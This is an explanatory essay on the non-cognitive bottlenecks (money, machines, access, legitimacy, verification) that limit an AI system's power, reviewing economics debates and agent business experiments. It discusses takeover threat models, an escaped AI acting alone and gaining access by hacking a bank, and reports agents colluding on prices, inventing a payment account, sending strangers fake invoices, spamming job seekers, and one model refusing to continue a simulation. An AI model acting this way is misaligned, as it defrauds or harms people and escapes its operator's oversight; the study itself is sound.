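# What Stands Between a Capable AI System and Real-World Power: Money, Machines, Access, Legitimacy and Verification

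## Capability and power: what each word means

An AI system's capability is what it can work out or produce when someone gives it a task and the tools for it. Its power is its ability to bring about intended effects in the world, including against resistance. In everyday talk about AI, people use "intelligence" for both, and often this causes no confusion. The distinction matters when considering what a very capable system could get done, because acting in the world takes things that reasoning does not supply: money, machines, permission, other people's acceptance, and time to find out whether an action worked.

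Mathematics and shopkeeping show the gap between capability and power. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released an AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since the nineteenth century. In 2025 an earlier Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money. The comparison is loose because the shopkeeper was a much weaker model, but the jobs also differ in kind. A proof needs a problem, a computer and a way to check the steps, whereas a shop needs stock, suppliers who deliver, customers who pay, and some months to learn which guesses about them were wrong.

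The strongest AI systems of December 2026 can prove hard theorems and write large programs, but they do less well at open-ended work. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI proofs of what Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of P≠NP, which is the best-known open problem in computer science. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, reports both fascination and unease among researchers in the field. In May, Google announced that a team of its agents had written an operating system for about $917 in model fees. Agents are AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps, with little human direction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, complained that Google had released neither the code nor the many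 thousands of lines of instructions. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of task without getting stuck. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify and tasks where it is not. They report that, in their first tests, expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

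### Four accounts of power

Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as the production of intended effects. This definition covers a farmer who drains a field as well as a general who takes a city. It also allows a rough comparison between two people with similar desires. If one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power.

Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922) defines power only in relations between people. It is the chance that someone can carry out their own will even when others resist, whether that chance rests on money, weapons, charm, a legal title or anything else. Weber found this concept too shapeless for sociology and preferred to study domination, the chance that people will obey a command.

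In "The Concept of Power" (1957), Robert Dahl proposed a definition meant to make power measurable: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a bystander who orders drivers to keep right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway, but a police officer who directs them into a side street does. Likewise, a chatbot whose advice a company follows has power over the company only to the extent that the advice changes what the company does.

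In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss argues that power is an ability. He criticizes equating it with its exercise, as if a person had power only while using it, or with the resources it comes from, as if money were itself power no matter who held it or what it could buy. He also distinguishes two senses of ability. A poor person has the ability to eat caviar, since their teeth and stomach are up to the job, but is not able to eat it as things stand because they have no caviar. An AI system's capability is like ability in the first sense, while its power also depends on what is available to it.

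The definition at the head of this section draws on all four. It takes intended effects from Russell because a system that runs a factory acts on things as well as people, and Weber and Dahl cover only power over people. It takes the clause about resistance from Weber because much of the worry about powerful AI is about what it could do if somebody tried to stop it. It follows Morriss in treating power as an ability, meaning what a system can do in its actual circumstances. A system can therefore have power it never uses, so the fact that it has not used power does not prove it has none. Dahl's test applies wherever the effect depends on another person's choice.

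Philosophers disagree about whether a language model intends anything. Here, an effect can count as intended if the system's plan aims at it or if the system's operator asked for it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and lends it resources.

Writers on AI takeover often define power more loosely, as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Money and computers then count as power in themselves. This definition is useful for guessing what an AI might try to acquire, but less useful for asking how an AI without these things would get them.

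### Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction

The distinction is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their larger thesis is that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, as people build products on it and organisations restructure around it. They argue that "intelligence" is too ill defined to help with such questions, and is certainly not a single scale on which mice, people and machines can be ranked. They focus instead on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". This is wider than the definition above because it includes unintended effects, such as those of a leaking oil tanker, but the difference barely affects their argument.

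Narayanan and Kapoor lay out the standard worry about advanced AI as a chain in which more capability leads to more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. They say that people who expect superintelligence have given up hope of breaking the link between capability and power, and so rely on alignment, the effort to make systems act as people intend however powerful they become. Narayanan and Kapoor would break that link with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the principle of least privilege, a rule from security engineering that gives a system only the access its task requires.

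They think this is feasible partly because of history. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with people without technology, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent". From this they draw the stronger conclusion that there is no useful meaning of "intelligence" on which AI outranks people who have AI to help them, because people absorb each new tool into their own abilities. They allow for exceptions such as chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but attribute these to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks.

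*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, makes the obvious reply at length, which is that AI may use and build tools better than people do. It argues that technology came from intelligence, and that AI systems already use tools and can absorb other intelligences more literally than any person can. Comparing AI with "people plus AI" decides the answer in advance, because every improvement in the AI is also credited to the people. In chess, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the best computer alone. The paper estimates that the human had stopped contributing around 2013. Speed doesn't fully explain AI's advantage, since people's accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

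This seems right about the comparison between AI and assisted humans, and the proofs of November 2026 make it harder to reject. But it also means that the historical argument can apply to AI. If people became powerful by acquiring tools, an AI could do the same, and nothing in the history guarantees that tools stay with their makers.

The response says less about how an AI would acquire power. It accepts that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. The missing parts, it says, are courage, which a computer does not need, and goals, which people will give it. The computer can then hire people and other AIs. But hiring requires money for wages, and someone has to sign the contracts for a laboratory. Chess is a poor guide to this problem because both players start with the same pieces.

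A newer objection has the same limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. In *AI is not a normal technology*, a post on a pseudonymous blog, theahura (2026) replies that nobody has explained why AI could not do any given thing a person does, including manage other AIs. The blogger suggests paying enough people to record themselves doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. That may well teach a model how to manage a warehouse, but it would not give the model control of one.

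In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their case in a form that depends less on the comparison with assisted humans. They write that many of the limits to AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. This argument holds even if a machine can outthink any team of people. It has a weakness, though. They write that the limits are external "(and should be)", which adds a policy recommendation to a statement of fact, and a limit that exists because people maintain it lasts only as long as they keep doing so.

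They have also become more guarded about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own progress by automating AI research. In 2025 they maintained that their framework would stand even if this happened, though they granted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a conference keynote the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were describing bottlenecks as only the starting point of analysis. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and the next question is whether trials can go faster too.

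### Who holds the power

The same model, with the same capability, can have very different amounts of power depending on who supports it. Suppose the aim is to get a small chemistry laboratory running.

An AI acting alone, with no operator supplying resources or answering for what it does, has to find rent for a workspace, a name to put on the lease and someone to unpack the equipment. A copy of a model that had escaped its developer's control would be in this position. When an AI acts for a company, the company signs the lease and pays the suppliers, and the AI only has to choose the equipment and place the orders. The company gives the AI this power and can withdraw it. When a chemist asks a chatbot which centrifuge to buy and then buys it, the power belongs to the chemist, and the AI has increased it.

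The difference between an agent's power and its user's is a matter of degree and can shift over time. If an agent needs human approval for every action, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns, the human tends to become a rubber stamp, or the arrangement loses out to a less safe competitor. A company that rubber-stamps its agent's actions still owns the accounts, but the agent in effect decides how to use them. *Control Inversion*, an essay summarised in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025), goes further, arguing that superintelligent agents would absorb power from the people who built them instead of granting it to them.

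An operator adds little to an AI system's power if the operator gives it few resources. In 2023 an anonymous developer set up a bot called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It posted hostile messages on Twitter, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that the experiment was basically harmless. The bot's model was weak by present standards, so the episode cannot show whether a lack of capability or a lack of resources held it back. A much better model with the same Twitter account would still have needed a way to turn its posts into real-world action.

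Obstacles also depend on what the holder is trying to do. A hospital that wants to use AI in treatment has to train staff, satisfy regulators and change its routines. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can skip this slow organisational adoption. They worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about AI slipping out of control. Their critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* worries about both, but considers the most concrete catastrophic risk to be a person using a model to help design a pathogen, which requires no autonomous AI.

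### The five bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input that limits what anyone can achieve, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. The five bottlenecks that matter most for AI are all non-cognitive, meaning that better reasoning alone does not supply them.

Capital is the money used to pay for computing, goods and labour before any income arrives. An operator can supply this money by bank transfer, but an AI acting alone has to earn, borrow or steal it.

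Physical actuators turn decisions into physical change. They include robots and vehicles, and also hired people, who remain the most versatile kind.

Institutional access means being able to use the systems through which organisations act, such as bank accounts, contracts, licences and official databases. Most of these require a legal person, and an AI system is not one.

Legitimacy means that the people affected by someone's decisions accept those decisions as binding. Even if an AI drafted a flawless tax code, nobody would owe tax under it until a legislature passed it.

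The last is the speed of verification, or how long it takes to check that a result is correct or an action worked before anyone builds on it. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years.

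## What makes something a bottleneck, and when it is not cognitive

A bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. Bakers and ovens are complements, meaning that the work needs both and more of one is of little use without more of the other. Gas ovens and electric ovens are substitutes, because either can take the other's place. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists cover the whole range with one formula:

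Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, C is cognition (the thinking that goes into the work), and K is everything else, such as money, machines, materials and permission. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much cognition counts. The exponent r, which is never above 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), instead. It is below 1 when r is negative and the inputs are complements, and above 1 when r is positive and they are substitutes.

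Suppose a = 0.5 and K = 1. The effect of adding cognition then depends on r:

| r | Elasticity | Output at C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 | Unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

With r = −1, output can never pass 2 unless K rises. Going from C = 10 to C = 100 adds only 0.16, while doubling K at C = 10 takes output from 1.82 to 3.33, so K is the bottleneck. With r = 0.5 there is no ceiling, and the formula gives output even with no K at all (25 units when C = 100). That is roughly right for proving theorems, which takes little equipment beyond a computer, but clearly wrong for pouring concrete. The middle row, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, has no ceiling either, but each tenfold increase in cognition multiplies output by only 3.16.

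The ceiling also depends on a, the weight on cognition. With r = −1 and K = 1, it equals 1/(1 − a), so output could grow almost tenfold in a job where a is 0.9. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) gives a simpler example. In an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, making the writing 100 times faster may do no more than double the economy.

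### Essential and hard to improve

The idea goes back to William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that when some industries become much more productive, the slower ones take up a growing part of the economy and hold back its growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

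Their model treats the economy as a large set of tasks, combined by a formula like the one above with r below zero. If a superintelligence made some of these tasks infinitely productive, output would depend entirely on the rest. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Thermodynamics limits how much power plants can improve. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero, yet people still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the economy cannot do without those few tasks and they are expensive.

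Aghion and colleagues argue from their model of research that r should be negative. If machines could easily stand in for researchers, adding more machines would make growth explode even if nobody automated another task, and no economy has behaved like that.

They also consider whether C could produce K, which matters as much as r. The ceiling of 2 in the table holds only while K stays at 1. If K rises to 5, the ceiling rises to 10. In one of their examples, a self-improving AI also speeds up innovation in physical tasks, so productivity there explodes along with its intelligence. A footnote gives the opposite case, in which physical law caps what those tasks can achieve. An AI could also raise K in a more ordinary way, by earning money through cognitive work.

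### Estimates of r

Charles Jones, one of the three authors, has since tried to quantify this. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based on estimates for capital and labour that mostly range from 0.3 to 0.7. In the formula above, an elasticity of 0.3 gives an r of about −2.3, and unlimited cognition would then raise output by only 35%.

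Jones and Tonetti also find that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. A complement's share should fall when it becomes very cheap, but this fall is small. With r = −1 and a fixed a, a thousandfold increase in computing would have cut the share to almost nothing. The most likely reason it didn't is that people kept moving new work onto computers, which amounts to raising a. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened.

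The speed at which tasks move to machines may matter as much as r. The two economists run their model twice with the same low elasticity. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

Critics dispute the assumptions about automation in Jones's model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas real businesses have good reason to direct innovation at their bottlenecks. Coey would also add digital workers, which firms can accumulate in a way they cannot accumulate people. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects to the fixed set of tasks and expects growth of at least 30%, because automation would come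 earlier than Jones allows for. Neither critic has built the alternative model, as Coey acknowledges.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, come closest to the formula at the head of this section, with "physical" and "intelligence" sectors in place of K and C. They trace much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts to r, because people can assume complements if they expect a mild effect or substitutes if they expect a singularity. They assume complements, and take the value of r from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing. Those inputs don't match the two sectors, since a factory worker supplies both physical work and judgement. The paper's other evidence is indirect. For example, in a 2024 survey of Americans, people who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged over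 all workers. A ceiling would explain such small savings, but so would weak models or slow adoption.

AI research is one of the few fields where anyone has tried to measure how easily research labor can replace computing, and vice versa. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how each company's mix of computing and staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing with the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, because such experiments become more expensive as the models grow. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking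 is useless without extra experiments.

The same rough data thus support opposite answers. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing on research as on training each year. The answer still matters because, if computing and thinking are complements, AI that improves its own software would set off an explosion only if new ideas got easier to find as research went on. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set one off too.

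Other papers have had to assume a value for r or leave the question out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the middle case, r = 0, and gives cognition a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves shortages of experimental computing out of its model but acknowledges that they could hold back progress.

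### Waiting

Time spent waiting limits a project's speed in much the same way. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent thinking and 60 spent waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive or somebody to check finished work. Making the thinking ten times faster cuts the project to 64 days. Even infinitely fast thinking would cut it only to 60 days, or 1.67 times the original speed.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It is also the formula above with r = −1 and a = 0.4. Nobody needs to estimate r for steps that follow one another, because r = −1 follows from adding up the days each step takes.

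The limit assumes that the waits stay the same. If the 60 days consist of three 20-day experiments, a better scientist might choose the right experiment first and finish in 20 days, five times faster than the original project. Running all three at once would also take 20 days if none depends on another's result, but it would require three sets of equipment.

### Amodei and Fukuyama on the limits of intelligence

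In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed thinking about AI in these terms. He borrowed from economics to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2018 chapter, opens a later paper with the passage.

Amodei lists five things that limit those returns. Processes in the outside world take time, and a series of experiments in which each builds on the last may have a minimum length, however intelligent the experimenter. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Finally, no intelligence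 can break physical laws.

Money is not on Amodei's list, probably because he starts from an AI with a rich operator, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that can order materials and direct experiments. Chaos and physical law are on the list, but they differ from a shortage of machines or permits because nobody can relieve them by supplying more of something. Amodei describes the constraints from people for an aligned AI, which he writes would not want to break the law or harm anyone. He leaves open which of those constraints an AI willing to do either could get past.

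Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time, as greater intelligence makes it possible to work around them. For example, new laboratory methods might replace experiments on live animals. The history of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, suggests that some delays come from a shortage of ideas rather than unavoidable waiting. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it is based on, but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

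Some online commenters on Amodei's essay thought this too cautious. One asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks, given more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever devoted to any subject. This is a fair objection to certainty, but it does not identify a shortcut. Another suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people, but these are physical machines that somebody would have to build in large numbers.

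In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that a lack of intelligence is not the binding constraint on economic growth today, since people collectively have more cognitive ability than ever before. In his view, growth is limited by the difficulty of applying that ability to the material world, where designers still have to build things, watch them fail and try again. A smart machine might plan a better mousetrap, but making one takes capabilities that he thinks no machine controls.

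The mousetrap is a poor example for an AI with an operator, because a company can let its agent send the design to a factory and pay the bill. Fukuyama's other example is much stronger. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that advanced AI could bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that everyone knows what a good water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay for it, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers do not want the street dug up, the finance minister has other priorities, and in some places armed gangs resell water for a living. He concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand all this and still be unable to overcome it.

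"No way" seems too strong, since working out a deal that both the union and the shopkeepers would accept is partly an intellectual task. But the deal would cost money, and someone with authority over the pipes would have to sign it. A reader commenting below the essay replies that people who have had enough will force their governments to act, and that investors will build whatever is profitable. That may be so, but these remedies come from voters and investors, so they hardly count against Fukuyama's point.

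Intelligence itself may also have a limit. The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion (2026), finds that very capable AI has changed the world surprisingly little. He discusses a conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where little improvement is possible beyond some point. In the formula, this would limit how good each unit of C can get, whatever the value of r. Smith answers that even if no AI ever becomes vastly smarter than a person, companies can increase the quantity of C by running as many copies as they have computers for, whereas the number of people depends on the birth rate. He grants that physical tasks would then need robots.

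### A test for non-cognitive failure

When an AI system fails at a task, it is often unclear whether it lacked capability or resources. Two tests can help distinguish these causes. The first substitutes a more capable model while keeping the budget, tools, accounts and deadline fixed. The second keeps the original model and gives it more of what it seemed to lack, such as money, a machine, a licence or time. If only the better model succeeds, the bottleneck was cognitive, and if only the extra resources help, it was non-cognitive. Sometimes either change is enough, so capability and resources are substitutes for that task, and sometimes the task needs both.

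The resource added in the test must not also supply cognitive capability. If an agent spends the added money on a consultant who solves the problem, the test has in effect added capability as well as money. The result also depends on the deadline, because a better model given an extra year might acquire the missing resource by itself.

An agent that runs a business for months may forget in May what a supplier promised in March. Storage costs next to nothing, so the first thing to try is giving the same model a file that it can write in and search. If that fixes the problem, the agent lacked a resource. If the agent didn't think the promise worth recording, or recorded it and never looked it up, only a better model will help. Poor memory that persists in a well-equipped agent is therefore probably a cognitive failure.

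It is less clear whether unreliability is a cognitive bottleneck. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step wrong 1% of the time. The model finishes the job in about 37% of attempts. A better model that errs once in a thousand steps finishes in about 90%. But the operator could also run three copies of the original model and take the majority answer at each step, which would raise the success rate to about 97% if the copies made mistakes independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but spending more money on extra copies can still partly make up for a less capable model.

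Trained refusal fails both halves of the test. Suppose a model could work out how to pick a lock but declines because its developer trained it to. A more capable model with the same training may decline just as firmly, and a larger budget changes nothing. The model lacks willingness, which the developer could supply by training it differently. Refusal lasts only as long as somebody keeps it in place, as do the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to maintain.

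Tacit skill, which people have but cannot write down, can also be a bottleneck. Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion uses the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Nobody, even at Zeiss, knows quite how the company does it, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread over many employees. A more capable model in a distant data centre would still lack those tricks. Smith suggests that companies with a similar problem, such as American refiners of rare earths, could fit their workers and plants with sensors, then let AI learn from the recordings and propose small experiments. This is only a proposal so far, but if it worked with an existing model, what had been missing was data and access to a factory floor. The bottleneck therefore looks non-cognitive at first, though capability might become the limit once the recordings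 existed.

Having a different person send the same message can help show why an attempt at persuasion failed. If a finance minister ignores a plan for the city's water from an unknown address but approves the same plan when the mayor sends it, the unknown sender lacked standing, and rewording the plan would not have supplied it. If a better argument from the unknown address persuades the minister, the failure was cognitive. In both cases, the city still needs tax revenue to pay for the pipes.

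Access is hard to classify as a bottleneck because an AI system can sometimes get it by breaking into computers. A more capable model with the same computer and internet connection may find a flaw in a bank's systems that a weaker model missed, and use it to get in. The weaker model failed for lack of capability, even though a customer could get the same access only by showing identification. Whether access is a cognitive problem therefore depends on how the system tries to get it. Stolen credentials may also lead to money or machines.

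Bottlenecks hinder building more than destruction. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers. Making a product requires every link in the chain to hold, but an attacker who hacks the financial system or a virology laboratory has to break only one. An AI that lacks an input it needs to run a bank may still be able to damage one.

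### Binding, loosening or largely gone

A bottleneck is *binding* if deployed AI systems still regularly fail for lack of the input, and a more capable model with the same resources would do little better. It is *loosening* if some AI systems now do what the bottleneck used to prevent, but only in certain places, on a small scale, or with people stepping in at the difficult moments. It is *largely gone* if AI systems routinely do what it used to prevent, so projects seldom fail for lack of the input.

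A bottleneck's position on the scale depends on what happens in practice. A company's video of a robot folding shirts is weak evidence, and a robot that has folded them in a commercial laundry for six months is much better evidence. A forecast that robots will soon fold shirts does not change the bottleneck's position. A bottleneck can also move backwards, for instance if banks tighten their identity checks after a wave of fraud.

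Each bottleneck needs two ratings, one for an AI acting alone and one for an AI with an operator. If a company gives an agent $100,000 to spend, that isn't evidence that the same model could raise $100 without an operator. The ratings for an AI acting alone are less certain, because such systems are rare and anyone running one illegally has reason to hide it. A lack of known successes may mean that the bottleneck holds, or that few such systems have tried.

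## Earning money: what AI agents manage with real funds

Money is the easiest of the five inputs to convert into the others. It rents computers, buys machines, and pays wages and licence fees. It does little for legitimacy, and it cannot shorten a five-year drug trial. Still, an AI system that could reliably turn a small sum into a larger one would ease several bottlenecks at once. In the formula from the previous section, it would be using C to produce K.

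Earning money requires something to sell, customers who know about it and trust a stranger enough to pay, and a way to collect the payment. A language model can write a report or a small program in minutes, so making something to sell is often the easy part. Finding customers and winning their trust takes longer. Collecting payment usually requires a bank account. An operator can open one, but identity checks make this hard for an AI acting alone.

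In all the experiments below that used real money, people supplied the starting funds and the accounts. The results therefore mainly concern whether an AI can grow its operator's money.

### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave in business, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the test ends early if the model misses this payment for more than ten days in a row.

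On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. A line through the record-setting models rises by about $822 a month. The test's designers once estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets a harder problem. The model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It has to use sales, cancellations and complaints to infer how satisfied customers are and what they would pay. Competitors improve, customers' tastes change, and money spent this week may bring in nothing for a month.

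In the first version of the results, from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $47.1 million, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026). A July revision lowers that figure to $12.6 million and GPT-5.5's best result from $21.3 million to $33,260. A simple set of fixed rules, which used no language model, earned $15.8 million. Three models beat the rules in the June version, but none did in the July revision. Chen and colleagues noted that one of Fable's three June runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that in the other two an older model sometimes took over after refusals.

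The results vary so much that neither set of figures is a good guide to what a model would earn. Even within the July version, GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. In both versions, most models end up with less than the $1 million they started with. The July analysis suggests why a few did better. Early in the simulation, the stronger models forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately and put more of their advertising money into the channels that worked. One would expect this if the simulation mainly measured judgement.

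Competition reduces the profits. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo et al., 2026) put eight models in charge of eight identical companies, each starting with $500,000, that sold in the same market for 500 simulated days. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The other five models all lost more than the $47,000 lost by a fixed rule. Some of the winners' gains came from their rivals. When Sol ran a company instead of a rule, that company earned about $132,000 more, while the other seven together earned $221,000 less. An AI that does well against weak competitors may therefore earn much less once they use the same AI.

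Simulated profit should also be discounted because simulations leave out parts of the real world. In Vending-Bench a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues point out that it can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a competitive version of the game, the models began coordinating prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price that it soon undercut. A real shopkeeper who tried this would risk prosecution and losing a partner.

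The most important thing missing from these simulations is probably real customers, strangers whom an agent would have to persuade to type a card number into an unfamiliar website. In Vending-Bench 2, the number of customers who come to the machine depends on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. CEO-Bench models reputation and gives advertising uncertain effects, but it still uses a formula to convert spending into prospective customers.

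### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) moved the vending business into a real office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop at the company's San Francisco headquarters, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler without telling the model. Anthropic treated the shop as a preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources.

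The shop lost money, mostly through bad decisions. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink available online for $15, but the model only said it would keep the request in mind. It offered metal cubes without researching what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a while it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. Employees repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When one of them questioned the point of an employee discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were employees, the model agreed and announced that it would drop the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

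None of this came from a lack of customers. They worked in the building and knew about the shop, and one offered it a deal that would have made an $85 profit. By the test in the previous section, this was largely a cognitive failure, although Anthropic also blamed poor tools.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It also gave the model customer records, a web browser, the purchase cost of each item, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The company found it especially useful to make the model follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. A second AI agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied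 them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had the same weaknesses.

Anthropic changed the model and the tools at roughly the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The staff also grew tired of pestering the shop for deals, though they could still fool it when they tried. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, which American law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them it was illegal. Anthropic suspects that many such problems come from training models to be helpful, which made the shopkeeper act like a friend who wants to be nice.

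People also did much of the work. They delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and a human checked every purchase because the model could not pay suppliers by itself. Andon Labs had a similar arrangement at other sites. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, where Andon Labs staff may help with ordering and restocking for a fee if an agent asks.

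By June 2026 the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, doubted that humans could do much better than the AI at running the original machine. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he concedes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that agents do best when the operation is simple, and that the company's AI-run shop and café are messier. The article also describes a trial in which about 25 journalists placed orders with one agent at once. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the deadline.

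So an AI can now run a vending machine in an AI company's office at a profit, with help. This business is unusually sheltered, because the customers are a few steps away and know who backs it.

### Selling to strangers

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked Mac, a bank account, an email address, an account for taking card payments and the instruction “Make as much money as you can, starting now.” After 72 hours they had sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent had paid itself.

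Several agents had something to sell. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to audit computer code and got a programmer to recommend the service publicly in exchange for a free audit. When its email provider blocked its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Another agent, on Grok 4.5, sent so many offers of CV rewriting to job seekers that one of them started a public thread to complain. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages, wrote to 20 people and got no replies. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, in one case for more than 40 hours at a stretch.

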